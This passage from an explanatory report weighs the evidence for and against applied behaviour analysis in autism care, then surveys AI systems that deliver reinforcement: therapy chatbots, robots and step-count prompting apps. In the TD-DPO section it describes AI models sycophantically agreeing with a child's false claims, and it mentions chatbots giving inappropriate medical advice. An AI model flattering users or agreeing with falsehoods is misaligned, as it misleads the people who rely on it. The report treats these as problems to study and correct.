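Some later evidence supports him. Han and colleagues found a larger effect on language in programmes of 20 hours a week or more (0.72) than in shorter ones (0.34). But these were different trials of different programmes, so something other than the hours could explain the gap, and the confidence intervals overlap. The National Academies also cite a study by Erik Linstead and colleagues of more than 1,400 children, in which those with more hours mastered more learning objectives. A child who has more lessons will normally master more objectives, and the count doesn't show whether the extra lessons made the child's life easier.

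In 2024 Sandbank and colleagues tested whether hours per day, length of treatment or total amount of treatment predicted larger effects, using 144 studies with about 9,000 young autistic children. None did after they allowed for other differences between the studies. The National Academies note that other researchers have strongly criticised the methods of this analysis. It has the same basic weakness as the comparison by Han and colleagues, because studies of 30-hour programmes usually differ from studies of five-hour programmes in much more than hours. Those differences could hide a real benefit from extra hours.

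A trial that assigns the hours at random avoids this problem. Rogers and colleagues published one in 2021, in which they gave 87 toddlers either 15 or 25 hours a week of one-to-one therapy for a year, using either the Denver model or a more traditional behavioural programme. Neither the number of hours nor the type of therapy made a clear difference overall to language, other abilities or the severity of autism. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not test 40 hours. Still, a clinic should have better evidence that 15 hours would be worse before it recommends 25 for every toddler.

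According to the National Academies, 10 to 20 hours of ABA a week may help many autistic people, while those with profound autism may need 30 to 40. They reject any standard number for everyone, and they think the Defense Health Agency, which runs military health care, is wrong to ask for a dose of ABA as though it were an antibiotic, because children and their goals differ so much. Individual judgement is sensible, but analysts who set the hours child by child still need to know whether similar children usually do better with 30 hours than with 15.

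Researchers have also rarely studied programmes of less than ten hours a week, so the best-known trials provide little evidence about the few hours that most children with military coverage received.

### The National Academies and the Pentagon

TRICARE, the US military's health plan, does not cover ABA as an ordinary medical benefit because the Defense Health Agency holds that the therapy does not meet its standard for proven care. To meet that standard, federal rules require "well controlled studies of clinically meaningful endpoints" in refereed journals, or certain assessments and reports by expert bodies. Since 2014, TRICARE has paid for ABA through a temporary programme, the Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration.

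The National Academies' committee commissioned Brian Reichow and Erin Barton to review six meta-analyses, which combine the results of other studies. The meta-analyses covered children under nine in programmes of at least ten hours a week for at least six months. Reichow and Barton found moderate to large effects on IQ and small to large effects on adaptive behaviour. Language gains were more modest, and improvements in social skills and autism characteristics were too small to be clinically significant.

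In September 2025 the National Academies called the evidence for ABA "robust" and concluded that it met the Pentagon's standard. They recommended that TRICARE end its ABA demonstration and cover the therapy as a basic benefit. They also accused the Pentagon of holding ABA to a higher standard than the speech, occupational and physical therapy that TRICARE already covers for the same children.

The charge of inconsistency is the committee's best argument. A health plan that pays for one therapy on imperfect evidence needs a reason to refuse another on similar evidence. Calling the evidence "robust" is harder to defend. The six meta-analyses list 73 studies in total, but many are duplicates. With those removed, the committee counts at least 37 controlled trials, only four of them randomised. Because the six reviews draw on many of the same trials, their agreement provides much less confirmation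 than agreement among six independent reviews would.

The Air Force Times headline *Experts debunk DoD claim about autism therapy, demand its availability* (2025) is too strong, because the committee and the agency disagree mostly about how good the evidence has to be.

The Pentagon still maintains that ABA does not meet the standard. Its *Annual Report on Autism Care Demonstration Program* (2026) cites the lack of progress in determining how much therapy children need, which children benefit most and what results to expect. In fiscal year 2024 the programme cost $518.9 million and served 17,603 people.

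The department also analysed scores for 5,289 children who had joined since fiscal year 2022. Average scores improved by about 5 per cent on two of its three measures and by 0.4 per cent on the third. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the children would have improved as much without ABA. Children who received more of their authorised hours improved more on two of the measures, but families who can keep every appointment may differ from others in ways that also affect scores. Longer treatment was associated with better results on one measure and worse results on another.

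The department admits that these figures cannot show whether ABA works, but in 2020 it told Congress that similar data showed the therapy was "not working for most TRICARE beneficiaries" in the programme. The National Academies want the department to stop collecting the scores, because the tests take up families' time and nobody designed a study that could use the results.

On 26 June 2026, Senators Schmitt, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary that nine months had passed without action on the recommendations (Schmitt and Gillibrand, 2026). According to the Military Officers Association of America's article *Removing ‘Undue Burdens’ From Military Families Seeking Autism Care*, a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to report on its progress. No later decision appears to be public as of early December 2026. The demonstration's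 authority runs until the end of 2028, so children already in it can continue to receive ABA for now.

### Why competent reviewers disagree

In 2018 Reichow, Barton and two colleagues reviewed early intensive behavioural intervention (EIBI) for Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence. They found some benefit but rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Six years later, Reichow and Barton's work for the National Academies helped to support a committee's verdict of "robust". The findings are compatible because a Cochrane grade describes how likely new research is to change the estimate, while the committee had to decide whether a health plan should pay.

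Reviewers also define ABA differently. The National Academies and Han and colleagues count NDBIs as ABA, but Sandbank and colleagues put them in a separate category. Sandbank's review contains fairly good randomised evidence for ABA if NDBIs are included. Otherwise, almost all its remaining evidence for ABA is one result that depends on ratings by caregivers and teachers.

The National Academies took a broader view still, including individual techniques such as prompting and reinforcement. They found 65 meta-analyses of ten such techniques, with participants aged from one to 55. Most of this research uses single-case designs, which test a technique on one person at a time by introducing it and often withdrawing it, as in the ice-cream experiment in Washington.

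Single-case experiments are very good at showing that a technique changed a particular behaviour in a particular child, and behaviour analysts are right that many medical reviewers undervalue them. But an experiment that lasts a few weeks can't show whether two years of therapy were worth having. A child can learn to name pictures and still be no more independent two years later. Sandbank and colleagues included only group studies, which excluded most of this research. The single-case studies can help a reader judge whether prompting works, but the randomised trials deserve more weight when a parent is considering 30 hours of therapy a week.

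### Who carried out the research, and what they measured

Most of the studies that Rodgers and colleagues examined came from groups that also delivered the therapy. Conflicts of interest are common in the field. In 2021 Kristen Bottema-Beutel, Shannon Crowley and colleagues checked 150 reports of group studies on early autism interventions of all kinds and found that at least one author had a conflict in 70 per cent of them. Only about 6 per cent of the reports with a conflict had fully accurate disclosures.

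Bottema-Beutel and Crowley checked a year of autism intervention research in eight ABA journals. In 84 per cent of studies, at least one author worked as an ABA provider or trained providers, but only 2 per cent of studies disclosed this as a conflict. Some overlap is unavoidable because researchers must know the therapy well to test it, and running a clinic does not necessarily make them dishonest. Readers still need to know about these ties, particularly when the same person delivers the treatment and scores the child. The critics are also a small group. Bottema-Beutel and Sandbank have worked together on several of these reviews, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

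Selective reporting is harder to detect. It happens when researchers measure several outcomes and publish only the ones that improved, or never publish a disappointing study. The usual check is to compare the article with a plan written beforehand. Rodgers and colleagues could not obtain such a plan for any of their ten studies, some of which date from before researchers routinely registered their plans. In a survey that William Shadish and colleagues published in 2016, researchers who use single-case designs were more likely to submit a study for publication if its effects were large. Depending on the example, between 4 and 15 per cent said they would drop one or two participants if the effect was small, and submit the rest.

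Even if studies reported all their results, much of what families care about would be missing. Rodgers and colleagues found that studies rarely measured quality of life, emotional wellbeing or mental health, and almost none recorded adverse effects. Some of the review's advisers, who included autistic adults and parents, doubted that IQ was a meaningful outcome. The National Academies adopted a definition of health that includes quality of life, but the trials of comprehensive programmes that informed their verdict mainly measured IQ and adaptive behaviour.

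Those two measures have some value, since adaptive behaviour scales record some of the skills that make a child more independent. But the scores don't show whether a child enjoys her lessons or dreads them. Most of the ten studies in Rodgers's review also stopped measuring when the children were about five, although Lovaas had promised savings over a lifetime.

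## What is known about harm?

Researchers don't know how often ABA harms children, mainly because most who tested therapies for autistic children did not record whether anything went wrong. In *Adverse event reporting in intervention research for young autistic children* (2021), Bottema-Beutel, Crowley and colleagues examined the same 150 reports on early autism interventions, including ABA, that they checked for conflicts of interest. Only 11 mentioned adverse events. One recorded that such events had occurred, and three recorded adverse effects.

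An adverse event is any physical or psychological distress that a participant suffers during a study, whatever the cause. It is an adverse effect if there is good reason to blame the intervention, and a lasting harm if it persists long after the intervention ends. *Errors of omission*, by the same researchers in The Transmitter, gives an example of each. A child's fever during a programme is an adverse event, an arm broken on a play structure during a session is an adverse effect, and a fear of a toy the therapist used that persists several years later is a lasting harm. None of the 150 reports mentioned lasting harms or described a systematic way of looking for adverse events.

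The absence of recorded events cannot mean that nothing happened. Toddlers catch fevers, so researchers who follow dozens of them for a year without recording a fever are not keeping track of such events.

Fifty-four studies explained why participants withdrew. In ten of them, at least one reason amounted to an adverse event, and in eight, to an adverse effect. Twelve others gave reasons too vague to classify. A family that leaves because the child screams before every session may therefore appear in an article only as a missing participant. These counts show that some children were distressed, but not how many, or whether ABA distressed them more than other interventions did.

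Bottema-Beutel and her colleagues also found physical injuries, stress among caregivers, and results in which treated children did worse than the control group in areas such as language or play. Some of those worse results are probably due to chance, since measuring many outcomes in 150 studies will produce a few negative results even if the therapy is harmless. The team thinks most participants probably suffered no adverse effects.

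Reporting was little better in a larger set of studies. According to *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science*, only 10 per cent of the 289 reports in Project AIM, Sandbank and colleagues' review of early interventions, mentioned adverse events, and eight described how the researchers had monitored them. Behaviour analysts record a great deal about each session, so clinics may well have notes on crying and attempts to leave, but parents who read the published trials can't see them.

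Dawson and Fletcher-Watson (2021), in *When autism researchers disregard harms*, argue that researchers have treated autistic people as though nothing could harm them, and then mistaken the lack of recorded harms for evidence of safety. They consider some common practices plausibly harmful, such as rewarding children with junk food, penalising them for flapping their hands, and conducting functional analyses, in which the analyst may repeatedly provoke a child into hitting herself. Therapy that takes up much of a child's week may also displace other things she needs to do.

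Their best point is that if a trial's scale treats a boy's interest in trains as a symptom, researchers will record the loss of that interest as an improvement. Fletcher-Watson includes herself in the criticism, acknowledging in a footnote that her 2016 trial of an iPad app for autistic children contained evidence of harm that she and her co-authors had not identified as such.

The two authors go too far when they call the promotion of intensive early therapy "inherently harmful" because the research behind it is uninformative. The lack of informative research leaves parents unable to weigh the risks, but it does not show that a particular child was hurt.

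### A survey of post-traumatic stress

The most disputed figure on harm comes from *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis* (Kupferstein, 2018), an online survey of 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers. Kupferstein, who is autistic, asked which therapies each autistic person had received and whether they had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a frightening experience, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge.

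Of those exposed to ABA, 46 per cent met Kupferstein's threshold for PTSD, and nearly half of those who met it had extreme symptoms. People exposed to ABA were 86 per cent more likely to meet the threshold than people who were not. The increase was 41 per cent for adults and 130 per cent for children. Kupferstein predicted that nearly half of autistic children would meet the threshold four weeks after starting ABA.

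In *Evaluating Kupferstein's claims of the relationship of behavioral intervention to PTSS* (2018), Leaf, Ross and colleagues replied on behalf of a special interest group of behaviour analysts. They pointed out that Kupferstein had not confirmed anyone's autism diagnosis, and that some of the adults had diagnosed themselves. She had also put every form of ABA into one category, so a reader can't tell whether the symptoms were associated with 40 hours of drills or a few hours of play. Caregivers had to report another person's private experiences, such as thoughts and nightmares. Some questions were leading, including "were you embarrassed of the therapy you were receiving?" Kupferstein had modelled her questions on a checklist that clinicians use to screen for PTSD, but the checklist alone is not enough to diagnose it.

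Leaf and colleagues were also right that a survey like this can't establish cause. Respondents reported symptoms at one point in time, so their answers can't be used to predict what will happen to a child in the first four weeks of therapy.

The survey could have inflated the rate of symptoms if people with symptoms were more likely to answer it. Suppose 1,000 people had ABA and 200 of them have symptoms. If half of those with symptoms answer but only 15 per cent of the others do, the sample contains 100 people with symptoms and 120 without, giving a rate of 45 per cent when the true rate is 20. Adding a comparison group of people who never had ABA does not necessarily correct the error, because people who blame ABA for their distress have an extra reason to take part. Kupferstein recruited partly through social media and support groups. But at least half of the participants were recruited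 by email through a research registry, according to *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, so online campaigners cannot account for the whole sample.

Post-traumatic stress is also common among autistic people in general. *Autism, Obesity, and PTSD Among Adolescents and Young Adults* cites research in which more than 40 per cent of autistic people reported PTSD symptoms within the past month. Bullying, accidents, violence and overwhelming noise may all contribute. The figure of 46 per cent is therefore weak evidence about ABA on its own, and Kupferstein's case depends on the comparison between people who were exposed to ABA and people who were not.

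Some of the criticism is weaker. Leaf and colleagues treat Kupferstein's decision to test a hypothesis as a sign of bias, although scientists routinely test hypotheses. They also quote another behaviour analyst's remark that "ABA done badly is, in fact, not really ABA". By that definition, no survey could count against ABA, because any therapy that hurt someone would no longer be ABA. The caregivers, whose answers produced the larger increase, rated their satisfaction with ABA as neutral or mildly positive on average, so they had no obvious wish to condemn it.

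Chown, Hughes and colleagues (2019) defended the survey in *Response to Leaf et al.’s critique of Kupferstein’s finding*, but accepted that it had methodological problems. They noted that Kupferstein had worked alone and without funding, whereas the special interest group and an anonymous supporter of ABA had paid for the critique. That funding is a good reason to read the critique carefully, but it does not fix the survey's problems. Chown and colleagues also wanted people to take the finding seriously until clear evidence emerged against it. More usefully, they suggested that researchers with no ties to ABA or its rivals should repeat the study with better methods. Kupferstein compared symptoms again in *Why caregivers discontinue applied behavior analysis (ABA) and choose communication-based autism interventions* (2019), but a second study by the same author is not independent confirmation.

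### Hospital admissions in insurance records

Insurance records avoid the problem of who chooses to answer a survey. Aguirre Mtanous, Koenig and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Applied Behavior Analysis*, used claims from a national database of privately insured Americans under 18. They matched 17,120 autistic young people who had received ABA with the same number who had no record of it. They also sorted the ABA recipients into four groups by how much therapy they had received. Aguirre Mtanous and colleagues reported these results:

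| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Mental health hospitalisation | Odds 30% higher with ABA (odds ratio 1.30, p < 0.001) |
| Number of such hospitalisations | Rate 32% higher with ABA (incidence rate ratio 1.32, p < 0.001) |
| Length of hospital stay | No relationship with the amount of ABA |
| PTSD | No relationship with the amount of ABA |
| Suicidality | No relationship with the amount of ABA |

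An odds ratio of 1.30 means that if 30 in every 1,000 autistic young people without ABA went into hospital, about 39 in every 1,000 with ABA would. In a sample this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A much more likely explanation is that children in greater distress were sent to ABA. Parents and doctors often turn to it because a child is hitting people or hurting himself, and the same behaviour can put him in hospital. Healio's *Psychiatric comorbidities increase odds of hospitalization among youth with ASD* (2024) describes a study in which autistic young people with impulse control disorders had about seven times the odds of psychiatric hospitalisation, and those with disruptive behaviour disorders had about two and a half times the odds.

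Suppose ABA has no effect on hospitalisation. One per cent of children without an impulse control disorder go into hospital, and 7 per cent of those with one do. If 10 per cent of the comparison group have the disorder, 16 in every 1,000 will be hospitalised. If 18 per cent of the ABA group have it, about 21 in every 1,000 will be, which is 30 per cent more. Matching can prevent this error only where the records contain the relevant difference, and insurance claims may include a diagnosis but not how often a child bites a sibling.

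Other errors could hide harm. Some of the comparison children may have had ABA through a school or another insurer, which would make the two groups more alike than they appear. The database records PTSD only if a clinician recognises it, which is difficult in a child who can't describe a memory. The null result for PTSD is therefore limited reassurance. Because everyone was under 18, the study could not test whether distress appears later, as many autistic adults report.

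Researchers could learn more by comparing each child's hospital admissions before and after therapy began. If children who later had ABA were already being admitted more often, the therapy could not have caused that earlier difference.

### What adults remember

Interviews can reveal kinds of harm that databases were not designed to record. *'Recalling hidden harms'* (McGill and Robinson, 2020) drew on interviews and anonymous questionnaires with ten autistic adults who had had ABA as children. They were recruited through ABA organisations, social media and autism groups. Participants mostly described the therapy as harmful, including to their sense of themselves as autistic people. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that some adults in interviews published by Anderson in 2022 also felt that ABA had taken priority over their schoolwork. Others valued skills they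 had kept, such as recognising emotions.

In a Dutch study, *Experiences of Autistic Individuals, Caregivers and Healthcare Providers with ABA-Derived Therapies*, Jonkman, den Hartog and colleagues (2025) held focus groups and then surveyed 219 people. One autistic adult remembered a therapist pulling a teddy bear from their hands and withholding it until they did the task properly. A parent said her son would never have started speaking without ABA. The survey asked about positive and negative results separately, and many people reported both.

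| Who answered | Reported positive results | Reported negative results |
|---|---|---|
| 33 autistic adults | 73% | 76% |
| 45 parents | 87% | 49% |
| 28 legal representatives of autistic adults | 82% | 32% |
| 113 professionals | 100% | 49% |

The adults rated their satisfaction at 5.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for parents. The two groups were describing different therapies for different people, so the gap does not show that parents fail to notice what their children suffer. The adults had received ABA about 21 years earlier, at an average age of 16, while the parents' children had received it about three and a half years earlier, at about six. Over 90 per cent of the adults had an average or above-average IQ, whereas at least a third of the children had an intellectual disability. The time since therapy may partly explain the gap, since adults who had received ABA longer ago were less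 satisfied.

A study of 33 adults is too small to estimate reliably how often ABA does harm. The researchers struggled to recruit autistic adults and found people with good experiences easier to reach than people with bad ones, so relying on volunteers may not have skewed the study towards complaints.

*Building on Common Ground* (D'Agostino, Bhana-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that 33 autistic adults worried more about harm from ABA than did 37 parents whose children had received it. The adults did not need to have received ABA themselves, so their answers are evidence of opinion and not necessarily of experience.

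### Masking and mental health

Many autistic adults believe that ABA harmed them by teaching them to mask, which researchers often call camouflaging. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Camouflaging* (Khudiakova, Russell and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on its link with mental health. The thesis *An analysis of the social aspects of camouflaging in Autism* describes a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which people who camouflaged more tended to have worse mental health. The strength of the link did not depend on the quality of the studies or the average age of the participants.

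It is less clear whether camouflaging causes poor mental health or results from it. Hiding one's habits all day is tiring, but someone already anxious may also hide more for fear of what people will think. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*, a review of earlier research, reports that autistic people describe influence in both directions. Some participants in one study found masking exhausting but blamed their poor mental health on their social difficulties. *Camouflaging in autism*, which followed people over time to investigate the question, starts from the position that nobody has established whether camouflaging causes mental health difficulties.

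The connection with ABA is clearest in lessons on eye contact and quiet hands, where a child practises appearing non-autistic. In a report by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network of Greater Boston, one of the volunteers recalled that therapists had presented the goal as social behaviour, but "in retrospect, this was learning to mimic" non-autistic people. People in the Dutch study also often mentioned masking as a negative effect. *A Passing Problem* finds that common research measures can also give a child a better score for passing as non-autistic.

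None of these studies compares masking in adults who had ABA with masking in similar adults who did not. Many people learn to mask without any therapy, and teachers, classmates and employers can all reward them for seeming ordinary. The adults in Kupferstein's survey were diagnosed at 25 on average, so many were diagnosed too late to have had ABA for autism in early childhood. *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?* also cites evidence that non-autistic people who hide autistic traits have more anxiety and depression.

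The evidence gives therapists good reason not to teach a child to hide harmless habits, because the benefit is doubtful and habitual hiding may be harmful. It is not enough to estimate how much of an adult's distress came from ABA.

### Do trials of AI products record adverse effects?

Studies of therapy chatbots mostly don't report monitoring for harm. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of chatbots that compose their own replies. Only two reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what would count as one.

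Both studies found problems. Researchers testing Woebot recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. In the trial of another chatbot, Therabot, clinicians supervised every response and had to step in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. These figures are useful because the researchers monitored for problems, and a study with no monitoring would have looked safer.

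Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. That is a sensible precaution in an early trial, but it means the trial provides no evidence about how the product will affect suicidal people, who can download it once it is on sale.

Reviews of related products found similar gaps. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* covers 37 studies of digital self-help for young people, some of which did not involve AI. Only eight reported on adverse events. Two studies relied on participants to tell staff if they were distressed. Researchers can ask everyone without difficulty, however. In one study, they asked adolescents whether their anxiety was worse after the programme, and four out of 80 said it was. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no reports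 of serious adverse events caused by a chatbot, but many of the studies it covers did not report on adverse events.

These reviews concern mental health products, so their counts can't be applied to fitness coaches or to companions that people use for friendship. Companies that sell such products can usually see when a user stopped opening the app, but unless they ask why, they can't tell whether she got bored or left because the app was making her miserable.

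## Which AI systems are used to reinforce behaviours that someone has chosen?

Software can now do several of a behaviour analyst's tasks, such as watching for a target behaviour, deciding what to say next and giving praise. Some of these systems are for autistic children. Others prompt adults to walk more, or monitor how politely workers serve customers. In each case, someone chose the target behaviour before the system went into use.

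### Software that delivers ABA

In *AI-Augmented Behavior Analysis for Children with Developmental Disabilities*, Ghafghazi, Carnett and colleagues (2021) proposed that machines do much of the analyst's observing. They argued that collecting data leaves analysts less time to treat children with empathy, and that people record behaviour unreliably. In their design, cameras, microphones and motion sensors follow the child, and electrodes can record brain activity. Software is meant to detect hitting, biting and screaming, but also repetitive movements and repeated words. A game might move a child to another level when he starts a repetitive movement.

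Clinicians would choose the targets, and games or virtual reality would deliver the rewards. The article reports no trial. An automatic count of blows to the head could be very useful to an analyst who now has to count them herself. Greater accuracy may be a drawback for harmless habits such as repeating phrases, because a sensor could flag every instance, including those a human therapist would let pass.

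Language models have since made it possible to automate the therapist's side of the conversation. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance*, built ASDAgent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to play a therapist teaching a child to talk about everyday topics such as buying fruit. It works in text only. At each turn, the model first sorts the child's last reply as relevant, irrelevant, repetitive or missing. It then picks one of six strategies:

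- give an instruction or ask a question
- give partial help, such as a choice of two answers
- give full help, by supplying the answer
- reinforce, usually with praise
- do something else, such as acknowledge what the child said
- pause and wait

If a child doesn't answer when the therapist asks what grapes taste like, partial help might be "Are they sweet or sour?", and "sweet" would earn praise. The model can use several strategies in one turn, but it has to pause after an instruction. A checking step deletes any words that don't fit the chosen strategy, such as a new question at the end of some praise. This step changed about a quarter of the turns.

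The researchers recorded Chinese-language lessons at five treatment centres, using a microphone in the therapist's coat pocket. They kept 764 conversations with 83 children, whose average age was about five. They used GPT-4o without retraining it. From the recordings they took test cases and the statistics for a second program that imitates autistic children. They also trained smaller models on real and invented lessons. In the recordings, children gave a relevant reply 64 per cent of the time after praise, more often than after any other strategy. That doesn't prove the praise worked, because therapists mostly praise a child who is already answering well.

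Lai and colleagues report that ASDAgent's strategies matched the human therapist's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Experts gave its invented lessons 3.98 out of 4 for following ABA, compared with 4.00 for real ones, though they rated an invented lesson as equal to or better than a real one in only 37 per cent of comparisons. In the part of the testing that the paper calls "real autism intervention", the model was only predicting a therapist's next words from transcripts. Nobody has yet used ASDAgent with a child, and its developers recommend it for training therapists or for making suggestions that a therapist reviews. Their scores also take the therapist as the standard, so if she pressed on when she should have stopped, the model gets credit for doing the same.

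### Agreement as an error

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tries to stop such models from agreeing with the child. The researchers call this sycophancy, the usual term for chatbots telling users what they want to hear. In one kind, the child says something false, such as that apples are blue, and the model agrees. In the other, the child changes the subject or asks for something, and the model goes along with it instead of repeating the question. Their examples of these "evasive" replies from the child include "I want candy" and "I want to find my mom".

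To train this out, the team made 912 pairs of nearly identical therapist replies, one acceptable and one not. Training made the acceptable reply more likely and the other less likely. In the rejected reply, the words that differed between the two counted double and the shared words counted half, so that the model would change its answer without losing fluency. On 182 test cases, one model's share of acceptable replies rose from 58 to 92 per cent. GPT-4o scored 26 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56 per cent, though newer models have since replaced both.

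It is reasonable to correct a tutor that agrees that apples are blue, because it is teaching badly. But a boy who asks for his mother has not made a mistake. A behaviour analyst who looks for assent might conclude that he wants to stop, and could fetch his mother. In the training data, the model's only acceptable response is to return to the topic. In one of ASDAgent's invented lessons, the simulated child asks to play with building blocks, which the system labels irrelevant. The simulated therapist kindly promises blocks later, goes back to apples, and praises the child when he says that apples are red.

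Therapists, clinicians and other language models did the judging in both papers. Neither paper mentions asking an autistic person. For the longer conversations in *TD-DPO*, GPT-4o played the autistic child, so the distress was simulated.

### Robots and smart glasses

Therapy robots mostly teach imitation, turn-taking, eye contact and joint attention. Researchers and therapists choose these skills, and the reward is usually something the robot does. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a study in which a small robot called Cozmo stood between two coloured squares and changed its expression according to the child's answer.

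The best evidence comes from two randomised trials by Daniel David and colleagues, according to the review *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (Science Robotics, December 2025) reports both trials. The first had 69 children, aged 4.4 on average, who attended 12 sessions in a clinic. The second had 63 children, aged 5.9 on average, and used a portable robot for five sessions, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026). In both, children taught with a robot did about as well as children who had conventional therapy. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration for the university's robot trial lists discrete trial training as part of the conventional treatment.

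The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) notes that neither trial had a group without therapy. The robot may be as good as a therapist, but without such a group the trials can't show how much either helped. A human mediator also sat in on the clinic sessions, so they did not test leaving a child alone with the robot.

Smaller trials are less conclusive. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined five studies of social and communication skills, with a total of 151 autistic children. The average effect was moderate (0.45), but the confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the robots might have been very helpful or somewhat harmful. In a trial with about twenty toddlers, some improved and others got worse, and the researchers warned that such robots may not suit every young autistic child. The robots' novelty may also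 wear off. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* describes a study in which joint attention improved while children gradually paid less attention to the robot.

A child can also get better at dealing with a robot without getting any better with people. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), Meng, Sun and colleagues studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had a Qrobot, a penguin-shaped talking robot with stories and quizzes but no set therapy programme. Half the families put the robot away for eight weeks. Children who kept it became less anxious, but those who went without it improved more in their interest in other people, their empathy and their ability to read emotions from pictures of eyes.

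Parents supplied most of these ratings and knew whether their child still had the robot. Of the 18 families who had put it away and stayed in the study, 11 said they had also begun doing more together, such as reading or playing outdoors. That extra time may have helped the children more than the robot's absence did. Still, the study measured how children behave with people, which most robot therapy is supposed to improve.

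There is less evidence for wearables. In 2019 Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford published a trial of Google Glass with 71 autistic children, all of whom were receiving ABA. Software classified relatives' facial expressions by emotion and relayed the result to the child. After six weeks, children who had used the glasses scored about 4.6 points higher than the others on a parent-reported scale of social skills. Other measures showed no clear difference. Google stopped selling the glasses in 2023.

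Critics mostly object to the behaviours chosen. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (2024), which draws on Keyes's work, examined 12 reviews of research on autism robots. Only one, which autistic people had helped to produce, seriously considered what autistic people want researchers to study. The robots are most often used to train eye contact, which many autistic people find uncomfortable or even painful. The other reviews generally promoted such risky research without discussing or measuring the harm. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) argues that robot researchers treat autism as a disorder to cure and autistic children as secondary to other people's purposes.

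This criticism also applies to how the trials measure success. In the 2025 clinic trial, "engagement" meant smiling and making eye contact, so a boy who finds eye contact painful scores higher once he has learned to put up with it. Supporters can reply that robots seem to make looking easier. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* reports that autistic children generally look longer at a robot than at a person, and that some studies found more eye contact with people afterwards. That would help a child who wanted to look at people but found it hard.

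### Prompts that learn when to arrive

Most people who use walking apps want to walk more. HeartSteps, an app developed by American researchers, suggests a walk of two to five minutes or a shorter break from sitting. In its first trial, 44 inactive adults used the app for 42 days, and five times a day it randomly either sent a suggestion or sent nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later analysis of the data. Compared with sending no suggestions, sending them only when people were at home or at work would have added roughly 55 steps to the next half-hour, which is 22 per cent of the average.

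Later versions used those results to choose when to send a suggestion. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the reward signal combined the user's steps in the next 30 minutes with an estimate of longer-term effects, since a prompt that works now may make the user ignore the next one. There was always some chance that the app would send a suggestion and some chance that it would not, so researchers could keep comparing the two. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) uses data from 82 people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a version for heart patients that is now in preparation.

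*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial so far. Google enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed data from the 7,711 who were eligible and had enough step data. Each day, the algorithm chose a prompt's theme from six options, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and its delivery time from two. Its reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their usual count. Other users got random prompts, prompts based on a survey they had filled in, or no prompts.

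| Learned prompts compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Prompts based on a survey | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, which is a small change for one person but could matter across millions of users. The trial's main planned comparisons were at two months, and by then the learned prompts had no clear advantage over random ones.

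An earlier trial reported a much larger effect. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, sent text messages to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19 per cent with messages chosen by the algorithm, 1.6 per cent with random messages and 3.9 per cent with only a weekly question about mood. But the analysis included only 168 of the planned 276 people. The algorithm also learned to send more messages, leaving out the motivational message 9 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the random system. Some of the gain may therefore have come from how many messages people received rather than which ones.

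Most of these messages are not reinforcement in the ABA sense. A suggestion to walk comes before the walk, so a behaviour analyst would call it a prompt. A message such as "You walked 8000 steps yesterday. Great job!" comes after the walk, and is a reinforcer if it makes that person walk more.

### Two prompts and two reward signals

Suppose a program can send one of two prompts. "How about a ten-minute walk?" leads to a walk 30 per cent of the time, and "You have a new badge to collect" leads to one 20 per cent of the time. The program starts without these figures. It receives a reward signal of 1 if the user walks within an hour and 0 if she doesn't, and it keeps an average of the rewards for each prompt.

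It begins by sending each prompt 50 times. In a typical run, the walk prompt leads to 15 walks and the badge prompt to 10, so their averages are 0.30 and 0.20. Each later result slightly changes that prompt's average. If the user walks after the next walk prompt, its average rises to 16 ÷ 51, or 0.314. If she doesn't, it falls to 15 ÷ 51, or 0.294.

From then on, the program sends the prompt with the higher average nine times out of ten and picks one at random the tenth time. Of the next 1,000 prompts, about 950 are walk prompts, which produce 285 walks, and 50 are badge prompts, which produce 10. The total is 295 walks, compared with 250 if the program had sent both prompts equally often.

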